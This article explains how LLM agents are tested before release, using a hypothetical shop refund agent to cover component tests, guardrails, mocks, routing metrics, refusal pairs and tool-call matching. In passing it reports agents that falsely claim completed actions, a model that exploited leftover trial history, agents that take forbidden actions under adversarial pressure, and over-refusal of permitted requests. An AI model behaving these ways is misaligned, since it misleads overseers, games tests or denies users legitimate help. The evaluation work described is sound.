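# Testing LLM agents before release: component tests, tool-call checks, LLM judges and end-to-end evaluations

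## How agents are tested before release

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with the software that lets it call tools and act over several steps. The software passes a user's message to the model, which answers with text or with a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The software runs the function and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the model has finished. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) name customer support and software engineering as the areas where adoption is growing in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*. Before releasing a new version of an agent, a company usually runs automated tests and uses the results to decide whether to release it.

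For example, a shop might have a refund agent that talks to customers by chat and has four tools. `lookup_order` fetches an order from the database, `check_eligibility` applies the return policy to that order, `issue_refund` refunds the customer, and `escalate` transfers the conversation to staff. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery.

### Why agents are harder to test than other software

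A conventional program normally gives the same output each time it receives the same input, so one run of a test is enough. An agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this variation by running coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming problems, for 60,000 attempts in all. An agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its ten runs. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model always choose its most probable next word, did not remove the variation, because the hardware and software that serve models introduce small numerical differences. Two runs typically diverged within the first few percent of the text and then produced different solutions.

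Results can vary much more between runs on a single problem than on an average over 500. One of the agents in that study solved 34.4% of problems on a first attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which one model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A shop that tested its refund agent only once on each case would learn rather little about how the agent will handle the next customer.

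Errors also accumulate over steps. An agent that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, assuming the steps are independent and it never repairs a mistake. At 98% per step, a five-step refund succeeds about 90% of the time and a twenty-step one about 67%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve this formula for the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate *s*, which is roughly ln *s* / ln *p*. At a 50% success rate, that is about 34 steps with 98% accuracy per step and 69 with 99%, so the extra percentage point roughly doubles the number of steps the agent can complete.

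The formula rests on crude assumptions, and Sinha and colleagues tested what happens without them. They gave models a dictionary of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without written reasoning, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier conversation, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect and lasted far longer, so the result applies less to current agents than to those of 2025. Still, a test that presents one step with a clean history misses how the agent's own earlier errors would have affected that step.

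A chatbot's wrong answer can cost a company money. Kohl and colleagues recall a Canadian airline that was liable after its chatbot promised customers discounts that did not exist. An agent with `issue_refund` can pay out the money itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. An average score doesn't show this because it counts a clumsy sentence and a duplicated refund as one failure each.

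### One refund request, from message to database

Suppose a customer writes 41 days after delivery to ask for a refund on the jacket in order 1042 because it does not suit them. The return window has closed. The shop's policy is to refuse politely and explain why, and to escalate only if the customer reports a defect or disputes the decision.

To turn this into a test, the team writes a *task*, which is a single test case with a defined input (the customer's message), an environment (a test database in which order 1042 arrived 41 days ago) and success criteria. Each attempt by the agent at the task is a *trial*. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, distinguishes two kinds of harness. The *agent harness* runs the agent's loop and executes its tool calls. The *evaluation harness* sets up the environment, starts the trials, records them and adds up the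 scores. A team that tests "the agent" tests the model and the agent harness together, and a fault in either can make a trial fail.

The agent first has to route the message, which means recognising it as a refund request rather than a delivery question or a complaint for staff. If ordinary code does the routing, a component test can check it exactly, without a model. Component tests also cover the tools. For example, `check_eligibility` must return "not eligible" every time it is given a delivery date 41 days ago.

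A second layer of tests compares the agent's recorded tool calls and their arguments with a reference. In a correct run, the agent looks up order 1042, checks its eligibility, and makes no further tool calls. The tests would flag an agent that looked up order 1024 or skipped the eligibility check. The agent's reply can be worded in many acceptable ways, so exact comparison is of little use, and teams commonly ask another language model whether the reply gives the right reason and keeps a decent tone. Because customers may argue back, some tests simulate a whole conversation, with another model playing the customer.

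Last, the test harness checks the database. The *transcript* is the full record of a trial, made up of messages, tool calls and tool results. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which here should include no refund for order 1042. The outcome can differ from what the agent says in the transcript. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation. The refund agent could make the opposite error, politely refusing the refund in the chat but issuing it anyway. A test that checks only the reply would accept that run. Accepting a faulty run is called a *false pass*, and rejecting a correct one is called a *false fail*.

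### Who or what does the grading

A *grader* scores a transcript or an outcome, and it can be code, a model or a person. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can be too literal. Anthropic reports that a grader on the research benchmark CORE-Bench marked down the answer "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". A language model used as a grader, or *judge*, can score freely worded answers against a *rubric*, a set of written criteria. However, it costs more than code, and its scores vary and need to be calibrated against those of human experts. Experts are slow and expensive, so teams reserve them for samples and hard cases.

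Most tasks need more than one grader. Anthropic gives an example of a refund test with four: a rubric for empathy and clear explanation, a *state check* that compares the final records with the correct ones, a list of required tool calls with a cap on the amount, and a limit of ten turns. The customer in that example is owed a refund, so the state check should pass only if the records show one, while the check for the late return should pass only if they show none. A suite needs both kinds of task, because an agent that refused every refund would get full marks if all the tasks were late returns.

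Sources disagree about how strictly graders should check the path an agent takes. Anthropic finds that requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls makes tests brittle, because agents find valid paths that the test's designers did not foresee, and it prefers to grade the result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* holds that measurement should cover the whole run. Both views have merit for the refund agent. It shouldn't matter whether the agent looks up the order once or twice. But if it issues a forbidden refund and then reverses it, the shop would want to know, even though the final balance looks correct. A sensible compromise is to forbid a few actions outright and leave the rest of the path open.

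### Capability suites and regression suites

Teams can use the same tasks for two purposes, and the score means something different for each. A *capability suite* measures what an agent can do. Anthropic recommends starting with a low pass rate, using tasks the agent struggles with, to leave room for improvement. For the shop, these might involve customers who confuse two orders, change their story halfway or ask to return part of a parcel. A *regression suite* checks for *regressions*, which are drops in performance on things the agent previously did well. Its pass rate should stay near 100%, and the team should investigate any fall. Once an agent passes a capability task reliably, the team can move the task to the regression suite.

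Whether "near 100%" should mean 100% depends on the behaviour. Husain (2024), in *Your AI Product Needs Evals*, calls the pass rate a product decision that depends on which failures a company will tolerate. Google's *Run evaluations*, documentation for web developers who build on language models, calls for a perfect score on core scenarios. The shop could reasonably accept an occasional stiff reply but refuse to ship a version that pays out on even one closed return in testing.

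A full score does not prove that an agent is correct. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) tests a food-ordering agent against a stored record of its earlier results and points out that such a suite can only detect change. If someone typed 60 days into the shop's expected results by mistake, the regression suite would pass an agent that repeated the mistake and fail one that gave the right number. The value of the test therefore depends heavily on the *golden dataset*, the curated and versioned set of tasks with trusted expected results.

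### Where the practice comes from

The practice of testing agents in layers comes from ordinary software. Mike Cohn drew the test pyramid in 2003–4 and published it in his 2009 book *Succeeding with Agile*. It has many small tests of single functions at the bottom, fewer tests of services in the middle, and very few tests that drive the whole program through its user interface at the top. *Test Pyramid* (2012), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, explains that tests through the interface are brittle, slow to run and take a lot of work to write. It treats them as a second line of defence. If one fails, a lower-level test was missing or wrong, and the developer should write that test before fixing the bug. The entry also says that lower-level tests would be unnecessary if high-level tests were fast, reliable and easy to change. The case for the pyramid is stronger for agents,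 because testing the whole system is slow, costs money for every model call and gives varying results.

Behavioural testing has a separate origin in language research. Before agents were common, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that developers cannot tell from a single accuracy figure where a model fails. Their method, CheckList, arranges tests in a grid, with capabilities such as negation as rows and three types of test as columns. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. An invariance test makes an irrelevant change to the input and checks that the result stays the same. A directional test makes a relevant change and checks that the result moves in the expected direction. One commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of simple negation tests. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost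 three times as many bugs as those without it.

The grid is fairly easy to apply to the refund agent. The agent must refuse the plain 41-day request, make the same decision when the customer's name changes, and grant the refund when the delivery date is moved to 20 days ago. Each such group of tasks gets its own score and is called a *slice*.

In *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 134 academic sources and 27 tools and proposed a four-step cycle: plan the evaluation, develop test cases, evaluate both before and after deployment, then analyse the results and improve the agent. They criticise test-driven development, in which programmers write pass-or-fail tests before the code, for assuming fixed requirements and one right answer and for stopping at deployment. The cycle is only a proposed process, but Zhang and colleagues present their own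 test harness as a working version of part of it, and say the harness's method descends from CheckList.

### The order in which the layers run

Run in sequence, the layers form a *release gate*, a rule that blocks a change or a release when test results fall short. Kohl and colleagues first test components alone, then components together with scripted answers in place of the live model, and then the complete agent. Each layer starts only if the previous one has passed. If `check_eligibility` miscounts days, a component test can catch the error before the team pays to run simulated customers.

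When a test is run depends largely on how long it takes. Zhang and colleagues ran 225 exact tests, which make no model calls, in 2.39 seconds. A single live conversation with the same agent took a median of 73 seconds, so running 225 in sequence would take over four and a half hours. They run the exact tests on every change and live conversations overnight or for a release. Google's schedule is similar but uses LLM judges earlier. It calls for 10 to 30 rule-based cases and about 30 judged cases before each merge of new code, about 1,000 fixed cases before a major deployment, and 1,000 fresh cases drawn at random for each release candidate, followed by human sign-off.

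Other guidance differs on which tests to run with each change. Block's *Testing Pyramid for AI Agents*, by the payments company's engineers, keeps live models out of the automatic checks on each change because they are too expensive, slow and erratic, and has people run the larger benchmarks on demand. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* recommends running the full suite on every commit, with every layer able to block deployment. Block's rule can miss harmful changes in the agent's behaviour. Donheiser (2026), in *Behavioral testing for AI agents*, imagines an update that passes all its unit tests and then runs a web search whenever a user says hello. Tests that replace the model with canned answers exercise the code around it, so a reworded prompt that made the refund agent too lenient about late returns could pass every one of them. The AWS rule addresses this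 problem but costs more, and given the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a gate that relied on one live run per task would block some good changes and let through some bad ones. For most teams, it seems better to run a small live set on each change to the prompt or the model and leave the long conversations for a nightly run. The evidence for any of these schedules is thin. Kohl and colleagues report qualitative benefits only, and say that no one has yet done a large comparison of development with and without such tests.

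Monitoring continues testing after release. It covers what real customers do, including things no test author thought of, but, as Anthropic notes, problems reach users before the team hears of them. AWS suggests an intermediate stage called a shadow test, in which the new version processes a copy of real traffic while customers see only the old version's replies. In a shadow test of a refund agent, the new version needs a dummy `issue_refund` because otherwise the shop will refund some customers twice.

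## Component tests for routing, refusals and guardrails

Part of the refund agent is ordinary code, which returns the same result every time it gets the same input. `check_eligibility` counts the days since delivery. `issue_refund` should reject an amount above what the customer paid, someone else's order, and an order the shop has already refunded. If every reported defect must go to staff, code can apply that rule as soon as a defect is on record. Code also assembles the prompt, the text the model receives, from the return policy, the order and the conversation so far. A team can test all of this without calling a model, by checking that each input produces exactly the right output. The most useful inputs lie at the boundaries, such as a delivery 30 days ago and one 31 days ago, or a refund equal to the price and one a cent above it.

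The model makes the remaining decisions. It works out what the customer wants, chooses a tool or a specialised sub-agent, and decides whether to refuse. These decisions vary between runs, so they need repeated trials, and many trials if a fault is rare. An agent that misroutes a certain message one time in ten will still pass all five of five trials 59% of the time. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents in long conversations, many of them with a simulated user who pushes for a forbidden action. GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest of the 13, failed in 3% of the set-ups when each was run once, but failed at least once in 8% of them when each was run five times. For GPT-4o, the figure rose from 23% to 42%.

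It therefore makes sense to put any rule that must always hold into code. A *guardrail* is code that checks what an agent receives or asks to do and blocks what the rules forbid. If `issue_refund` runs the eligibility check itself, the model cannot refund the 41-day-old jacket, however persuasive the customer is, and an exact test can confirm this. The model could still tell the customer that the money is on its way, so the team needs to test the reply with repeated trials. Zhang and colleagues found that a surprising share of their food-ordering agent was deterministic code like this. For example, its server recalculates every basket from the price list, and a test compares the total in cents and the list of rejected items with the expected ones.

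### Mocked tools and recorded model responses

To test one part of an agent alone, developers replace the parts around it with *mocks*, stand-ins that have the same interface but return whatever the tester specifies. With mocked tools, the tester can make `lookup_order` time out, or return two orders where the customer mentioned one, and run the agent with a live model several times to see what it does. With a mocked model, the tester writes the model's output, such as a request to refund order 1042, and checks that the guardrail blocks it. Test software can also replay a recorded response, which is saved output from a real model. Recorded responses preserve formatting quirks that a person writing a mock would leave out, but they go out of date when the team changes the prompt or the model.

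A single test can also alternate between mocked and live responses. Kohl and colleagues scripted the opening of a conversation with a driver-assistance agent, where the agent greets the driver and checks the vehicle. The live model took over when the driver asked for winter tyres, and the test checked that it looked up free appointments and booked one. The shop could likewise script the refund conversation up to the refusal and use the live model only to answer the customer's angry reply. Every trial would then start from the same point and cost less, but the clean history would again leave out the agent's own earlier mistakes.

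*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) points out that mocks guarantee success only if they match the real implementation. It also found that coding agents had written mocks in 68% of the repositories where they had worked on tests. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes moving a year-old system of IT-monitoring agents to current models, and reports two faults that mocks would have hidden. In one agent, the prompt told the model not to wrap its output in a code block, but the code that parsed the output accepted only code blocks. The older models were no longer available, and both newer ones followed the prompt, so the agent as deployed would have produced no charts. In another agent, the software serving the model dropped the results of tool calls whenever a system message was present, so the model repeated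 the same call until it reached a limit. The same system had worked behind a different server.

Tests with mocked model output pass in such cases because the person writing the mock writes output that the parser accepts. Siddharth and colleagues recommend a *contract test*, which runs the parser on real model output. A fresh recording from the new model would also have exposed the code-block fault. The team had to send live requests through the production server to find the other fault, and would need to do so again after each change of model or server.

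Many teams test this boundary between model and code only lightly. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examined ten large open-source agents. On average, the projects' own tests ran 44% of the lines that depend on model output and 41% of the branches, the alternative paths that code can take at a decision. The study also used mutation testing, which plants small faults in the code and counts how many make a test fail. On average, the tests caught 34% of them. A test can run a line without checking its result. SWE-agent's tests, for example, ran 45% of these lines but caught only 24% of the planted faults. In `check_eligibility`, a typical planted fault would change "more than 30 days" to "30 days or more", and only a test with a delivery exactly 30 days ago would catch it.

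Line coverage ranged from 5% to 93% across the ten projects, so thorough testing is possible. Xiong and colleagues also built a test generator for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time of writing.

### Planting faults one layer at a time

Component tests should show which component has broken. Zhang and colleagues tested this by deliberately breaking their food-ordering agent. Their suite has 238 cases in 23 slices, most of which cover one layer of the agent each. The cases consist of the 225 exact tests, which run in 2.39 seconds, and 13 end-to-end cases, which run separately. All 238 passed at the start. For each of seven layers, the researchers then replaced the layer's code with a broken version, ran the suite again, and compared the fall in the overall pass rate with the fall in that layer's slice.

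| Planted fault | Overall pass rate (points) | Layer's own slice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never escalates | −4.6 | −50.0 |
| Detects no signals of the customer's intent | −4.2 | −25.0 |
| Security scan lets everything through | −5.0 | −63.2 |
| Never rejects out-of-scope requests | −1.7 | −36.4 |
| Leaves customers' wording unrewritten | −5.9 | −80.0 |
| Never splits a request into sub-goals | −5.9 | −90.9 |
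| Matches no words to catalogue entries | −26.5 | −95.2 |

The first six faults were local. They changed the overall rate by 1.7 to 5.9 points and the rates on their own slices by 25 to 91 points. The seventh affected a layer whose output many other layers use, and it changed the rates on nine slices.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls in the right-hand column were almost guaranteed, because they wrote each slice to check exactly the layer they then broke. The two results they count as findings are that the overall rate barely moved, which they call masking, and that the damage mostly stayed out of the other slices. The broken layer's slice was the worst hit in five of the seven cases and among the three worst in all seven.

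Masking seems the weaker finding, since much of it is arithmetic. The out-of-scope slice holds 11 of the 238 cases, so even if all 11 had failed, the overall rate would have fallen by only 4.6 points. These tests are also exact and started from 100%, so a gate that required a perfect overall score would have blocked all seven faults. Masking is dangerous when a gate allows a drop of a few points, as gates on live runs usually must. In an exact suite, slices are useful mainly for showing the developer where to look.

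The separation between slices is better evidence, because it could have turned out otherwise. It also held in a repeat with 16 new cases for a second client of the agent, based on Starbucks Singapore's menu. Scores on the matching slices fell by 50 to 100 points, and for six of the seven faults no other slice's score changed. However, the same team chose the faults and wrote the tests. It also deliberately left the safety and pricing code unchanged, so the experiment did not cover the checks most like a cap on refunds.

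Zhang and colleagues also tested the suite on two real bugs from the agent's history. In one, the agent had refused reasonable questions about what it could do. In the other, it had lost track of an item that the customer picked from an earlier list. When they restored the faulty code and ran the suite, no slice's results changed, because no case covered either behaviour. The study therefore shows that slices can locate faults of a kind someone has already written a test for, but not that they catch the faults that arise in ordinary development. The researchers say that showing this would require bugs discovered after the slices were finalized.

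The experiment also produced a false alarm. The researchers first reused one running copy of the agent for all the passes, so orders placed in one pass were still there in the next. Tests that list a customer's orders then failed regardless of which layer was broken. Starting a new copy for each pass solved the problem. The refund agent has the same risk, since a refund issued in one test would leave the order marked as refunded in the next. Leftover data can also raise scores. Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials.

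### Empty slices and locked baselines

Four of the 23 slices, covering routing, memory, personalisation and reflection on past conversations, had no cases. The test harness marks such a slice as uncovered and leaves its pass rate blank rather than reporting 100%. A team could raise an ordinary average by deleting the cases that fail. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the change fails the gate if a slice that used to have cases no longer has any.

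The rule shows where tests are missing but does not supply them. The routing slice was still empty even though the agent had already failed in production to place orders that customers had confirmed, which a routing test could have caught. Very small slices also need a warning, because a score of 100% on one case means very little. Zhang and colleagues flag two such slices in the suite, one with a single case and one with three.

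The *baseline* is the stored result that the gate compares with each new run. For each slice, it lists the number of cases, the number that passed and the names of any that failed. Zhang and colleagues locked it at the agent's current behaviour, so their suite can detect when that behaviour changes but cannot confirm that it is correct.

A locked baseline also blocks changes that the team wants. Suppose the shop extends its return window to 45 days. The test that expects `check_eligibility` to reject a return 41 days after delivery will fail, and someone has to update the expected result. If that person copies what the new code returns, any mistake in the code becomes part of the baseline. It is safer to work out the expected result from the written policy before running the code.

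### Measuring routing

The shop's routing step sends each message to the refund process, delivery information or staff. Suppose the team labels 200 past messages with the right destination and runs the router on them. A *confusion matrix* counts the results, with a row for each correct destination and a column for each destination the router chose.

| Correct destination | Sent to refunds | Sent to delivery | Sent to staff | Total |
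|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 156 | 3 | 1 | 160 |
| Delivery | 6 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| Staff | 7 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

The router sent 183 of the 200 messages to the right destination, an accuracy of 91.5%, but it sent seven of the ten complaints meant for staff to the refund process. *Recall*, the share of messages meant for a destination that reached it, was 97.5% for refunds, 80% for delivery and 30% for staff. *Precision*, the share of messages arriving at a destination that belonged there, was 75% for staff (three of four). The *F1 score* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.95 for refunds, 0.84 for delivery and 0.43 for staff. The plain average of the three F1 scores, called *macro-F1*, is 0.74. A router that sent everything to refunds would have an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 0.30.

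Siddharth and colleagues had the same problem with real software. Of their 351 test requests, 289 belonged to one agent, so a router that always chose that agent would score 0.82 on accuracy and 0.23 on macro-F1. Their model-based router scored 0.943 and 0.827. A keyword router also had an accuracy above 0.9, but it almost never recognised requests for database queries, because they used the phrase "show me…", which the rules treated as a request for a chart. The deployed version tried the keywords first and used the model only if no rule matched, so it misrouted some requests that the model would have routed correctly. A program generated both the requests and their labels, so real users' wording may be less regular.

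Some test messages should contain a misleading keyword. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes 16 routing cases with accurate surface cues and 10 with missing or misleading ones. A rule-based router got all of the first 16 right and none of the other 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 26 right in each of three passes. A simple word-matching program that read the whole task description also solved all 10, so the router failed because of the text it read, not because the cases were hard. The researchers designed those 10 cases to defeat surface cues, so the router's score doesn't measure how often such messages occur in practice. With only ten cases, its score is compatible with a true success rate of up to 28% on such messages. For the shop, a suitable case would be "I don't want a refund, I want to know who left my parcel in the rain."

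The off-diagonal cells also help the team decide what to fix. When a model does the routing, it usually chooses by reading a short description of each agent or tool. According to *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (2025), requests are misrouted when a description omits something the agent can do or when two descriptions overlap. If most of the errors are mix-ups between refunds and staff, the team should probably rewrite those two descriptions first.

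Some messages need more than one destination, which a confusion matrix with one choice per message cannot represent. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) used 120 queries that together required 277 agent runs, or 2.31 agents per query. Of the runs its router started, 97.9% were correct (precision), and they covered 98.9% of those required (recall). The router chose exactly the right set of agents for 113 of the 120 queries (exact-set matching). A version limited to one agent per query had a recall of 33.2%, and could have reached only 43% even with perfect choices, because it could make just 120 of the 277 runs. Exact-set matching is the strictest of these measures, and it suits a shop where a customer might ask for a refund and complain about the courier in one message. None of these measures assesses the quality of the answers.

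### Requests to refuse and requests to accept

Refusal tests need valid returns as well as late ones, or an agent that always refuses will pass. The best protection is to test pairs of cases that differ in one relevant fact, such as a jacket delivered 41 days ago and the same jacket delivered 20 days ago. If the customer with the late return adds that the zip is broken, the agent should escalate. If the agent treats all three cases the same way, it is reacting to the wording rather than the facts of the order.

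Research on refusals began with simpler prompts. XSTest (2024) and OR-Bench (2025) measure *over-refusal*, how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound sensitive. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) still used both, with 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench, and counted direct and indirect refusals. A model that agreed to everything would score perfectly on harmless prompts, which is the opposite weakness to the one above.

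Asif and colleagues test whether tool-using agents refuse forbidden requests and comply with permitted ones. For some of the forbidden requests, they made a *safe twin*, which keeps the user's role, the task and, where possible, the tools, but changes the fact that made the request forbidden. In one pair, a finance analyst asks the agent to share a confidential report. The agent should refuse if the recipient is outside the company and nobody has approved the transfer, and comply if the recipient is an authorised colleague.

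Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the forbidden action in 4% of the adversarial conversations and Llama-3.3-70B in 7%, but Opus completed only 74% of the safe twins, while Llama completed 98%. Comparing the models only on forbidden actions would favor Opus and miss this difference. A model can be both cautious and useful. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the forbidden action in 2% of the adversarial conversations and completed 95% of the safe twins. Mistral Large 3 did badly on both measures, with 58% and 62%. The study's separate over-refusal rates are harder to interpret. Llama's 9% over-refusal rate and 98% completion rate add up to more than 100%, so they cannot be shares of the same runs.

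Claude Haiku 4.5 took forbidden actions in 41% of cases when these long conversations ran to their full length, but in only 12% when they stopped after one turn. A single-message component test of refusals is therefore better at finding an agent that gives in immediately than at showing that an agent will keep refusing through a long conversation.

The reason for a refusal matters too. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted models' refusals by the reason given, using harmful and benign prompts from *AgentHarm*, a set of tasks for agents. Qwen3-8B refused the harmful prompts almost every time. It cited only the harm in 84% of its responses, both the harm and a lack of the necessary tools in 12%, and only the missing tools in fewer than 2%. That last kind is still worth testing for in a shop's agent. If the refund agent turns down a late return only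 because `lookup_order` has failed, it passes a test that looks only for a refusal, but it might pay out once the tool works again.

Tests of whether an agent uses a tool also need both cases where it should and cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, the model was supposed to search for the weather but answer "who founded Apple?" from memory. A test set with only the first kind of question would reward a model that searched for everything, so the team wrote both kinds. The team still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to strike a balance between searching too often and too rarely.

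A single accuracy figure can hide both needless tool calls and missed ones. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on describing people, places and other entities taken from real chat logs. Each model answered once without web search, once with compulsory search and once when free to choose whether to search. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it. When free to choose, it searched for 32% of the questions and scored 0.85, but the detailed results showed both needless searches and missed ones. Mistral Small 3.1 never searched when it had the choice and scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when search was compulsory.

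Needless calls can make answers worse as well as waste money. One of the other models, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 150 of the 500 questions well without help, and searching made its answer worse on 32% of those. Searching improved its answer on 44% of the 350 questions where it needed help. Choosing the better of the answers with and without searching for each question, in hindsight, would have raised GPT-5.5's score to 0.94. That figure probably exaggerates what better decisions could achieve, because answers vary and picking the better of two tends to raise the score even if searching makes no difference.

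An agent can make unnecessary tool calls or skip necessary ones, and fixing one mistake can easily cause the other. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark of 18 environments with tasks that need a tool and tasks that do not. Prompts that discouraged unnecessary calls also suppressed necessary ones. If the shop wanted to save on database lookups, it could test the agent on both "How long do I have to return something?", which the agent can answer from the policy, and "Can I still return my jacket?", which requires `lookup_order` and `check_eligibility`. It should report the rates of unnecessary and skipped lookups separately, because an extra lookup costs a fraction of a cent, while a skipped one leaves the agent guessing whether a customer is owed money.

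## Checking tool calls against a reference

A tool-call check covers a whole run, rather than the single decision that a component test examines. It compares the calls in the transcript with a *reference*, the calls the team expects for that task. Ordinary code can make this comparison. If the jacket in order 1042 arrived 20 days ago, the shop owes the customer 80 dollars, and the reference has three calls: `lookup_order(order_id=1042)`, `check_eligibility(order_id=1042)` and `issue_refund(order_id=1042, amount=80)`.

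### Comparing a single call

The check starts with the tool's name. If the reference has `issue_refund` and the agent called `escalate`, the check fails without comparing anything else. If the names match, it confirms that the call includes every required argument and no arguments the tool doesn't accept. It then compares types, so an `amount` of "eighty" fails because the tool expects a number. Finally, it compares values. An order number has to match exactly, but the team might accept any of several refund reasons, or any amount up to a limit.

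Some of the most expensive mistakes show up only in the argument values. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to buy 150 shares at the market price of 457.23. An agent might skip the price lookup and place the order at 557.23, sell the shares instead of buying them, or order 1,500. Each of these calls has the right name, all its arguments and the right types. A tool may carry out any well-formed call, even one that company policy forbids (*Reason Less, Verify More*, 2026).

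Models also get argument values wrong when they write the references. In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026) had a model generate test tasks and expected tool calls from the tool descriptions alone. A judge model then scored the arguments for completeness, name, value, type, format and relevance. Wrong values were the most common fault by a factor of four to five, affecting 240 of 391 records, and a judge model from a different company found the same pattern. A team that generates its references this way should check the values by hand, because comparing tool names won't reveal these errors.

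### Syntax-tree matching

The best-known version of this comparison is described in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the paper on a public ranking of models by how well they call tools. The leaderboard's checker turns each call into an *abstract syntax tree*, which represents code by its structure, here a function name with branches for the arguments and their values. In a typical item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial port of the benchmark, the user asks for the chance of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls of a die that lands on six 60% of the time, and the reference is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. If a model gives the same arguments in a different order, the trees still match, whereas a comparison of the raw text would reject the call. The method works for thousands of tools because the checker doesn't need to run the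 functions.

When a request needs several independent calls, the check should ignore their order. *UniACE* (2026) restates the leaderboard's rules as instructions for a judge, which compares the calls' names, then their arguments, and then treats parallel calls as a set.

The leaderboard's current version, its fourth, adds web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. A personal guide to the benchmark, *bfcl guide*, reports that these agentic tasks make up 40% of the total score and multi-turn conversations 30%. Three groups of simpler tests make up the remaining 30%, including one that checks whether a model refrains from calling an irrelevant tool. In the multi-turn part, the benchmark runs the calls in a simulated environment and checks the resulting state. Syntax-tree matching, originally the core of the leaderboard, therefore now determines less than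 half of the score.

The method can be badly wrong on tools it was not built for. Agarwal and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.3-chat outputs with the leaderboard's checker and their own. On the leaderboard's single-turn items, the two checkers gave similar accuracies, 84.1% and 86.7%. Across all five datasets (155,611 entries), the leaderboard's checker gave 35.1% and theirs 85.8%. On one dataset, ConFETTI, the leaderboard's checker rejected every answer, while theirs accepted 53%.

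They traced the gap to five faults in the leaderboard's checker. It rejected lists for being in a different order from the reference, even when order was irrelevant. It also treated every argument in the reference as required, even if the agent had left it out because the tool's default was already correct. For example, if `issue_refund` had an optional `currency` argument that defaulted to dollars, the checker would fail every agent that omitted it when issuing a dollar refund. The checker was too strict about text details such as date formats, and it could not handle arguments nested inside other arguments. Finally, it sometimes confused a list of acceptable answers with an answer that was itself a list.

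These figures treat the new checker as correct, but it might accept some wrong arguments. It accepts longer text arguments if a small language model rates them as similar enough to the reference, and that model might treat "the zip was broken on arrival" and "the zip was not broken on arrival" as equivalent. Agarwal and colleagues tested the checker with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and an LLM judge. For a shop with four tools, the simplest approach is probably to compare order numbers and amounts exactly and use a different grader for any free text.

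### Comparing the sequence of calls

Once the check can match individual calls, it needs a rule for the whole list. The strictest rule requires the same calls in the same order and nothing else. A looser rule requires the reference calls in order but allows extra calls between them, and a third also allows the reference calls to appear in any order. Precision and recall, the measures used for routing, give partial credit. Here precision is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made. A *forbidden-call rule* doesn't use the reference. It prohibits particular actions, such as issuing a refund before `check_eligibility` has returned "eligible" for that order.

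Suppose the agent handles the 20-day-old jacket by looking up order 1042 twice and then issuing the refund without checking eligibility. The second lookup is redundant but harmless. Skipping the check is a fault, even though this customer was entitled to the refund. The first results column below shows the scores for this transcript. The other columns show the scores for variants with only the extra lookup, with only the missing check, and with the check made after the refund.

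| Rule | Extra lookup, no check | Extra lookup only | No check | Check after refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact order | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| In order, extras allowed | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Any order, extras allowed | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Precision | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Share of positions that match | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
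| No refund before "eligible" | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Correct final state | pass | pass | pass | pass |

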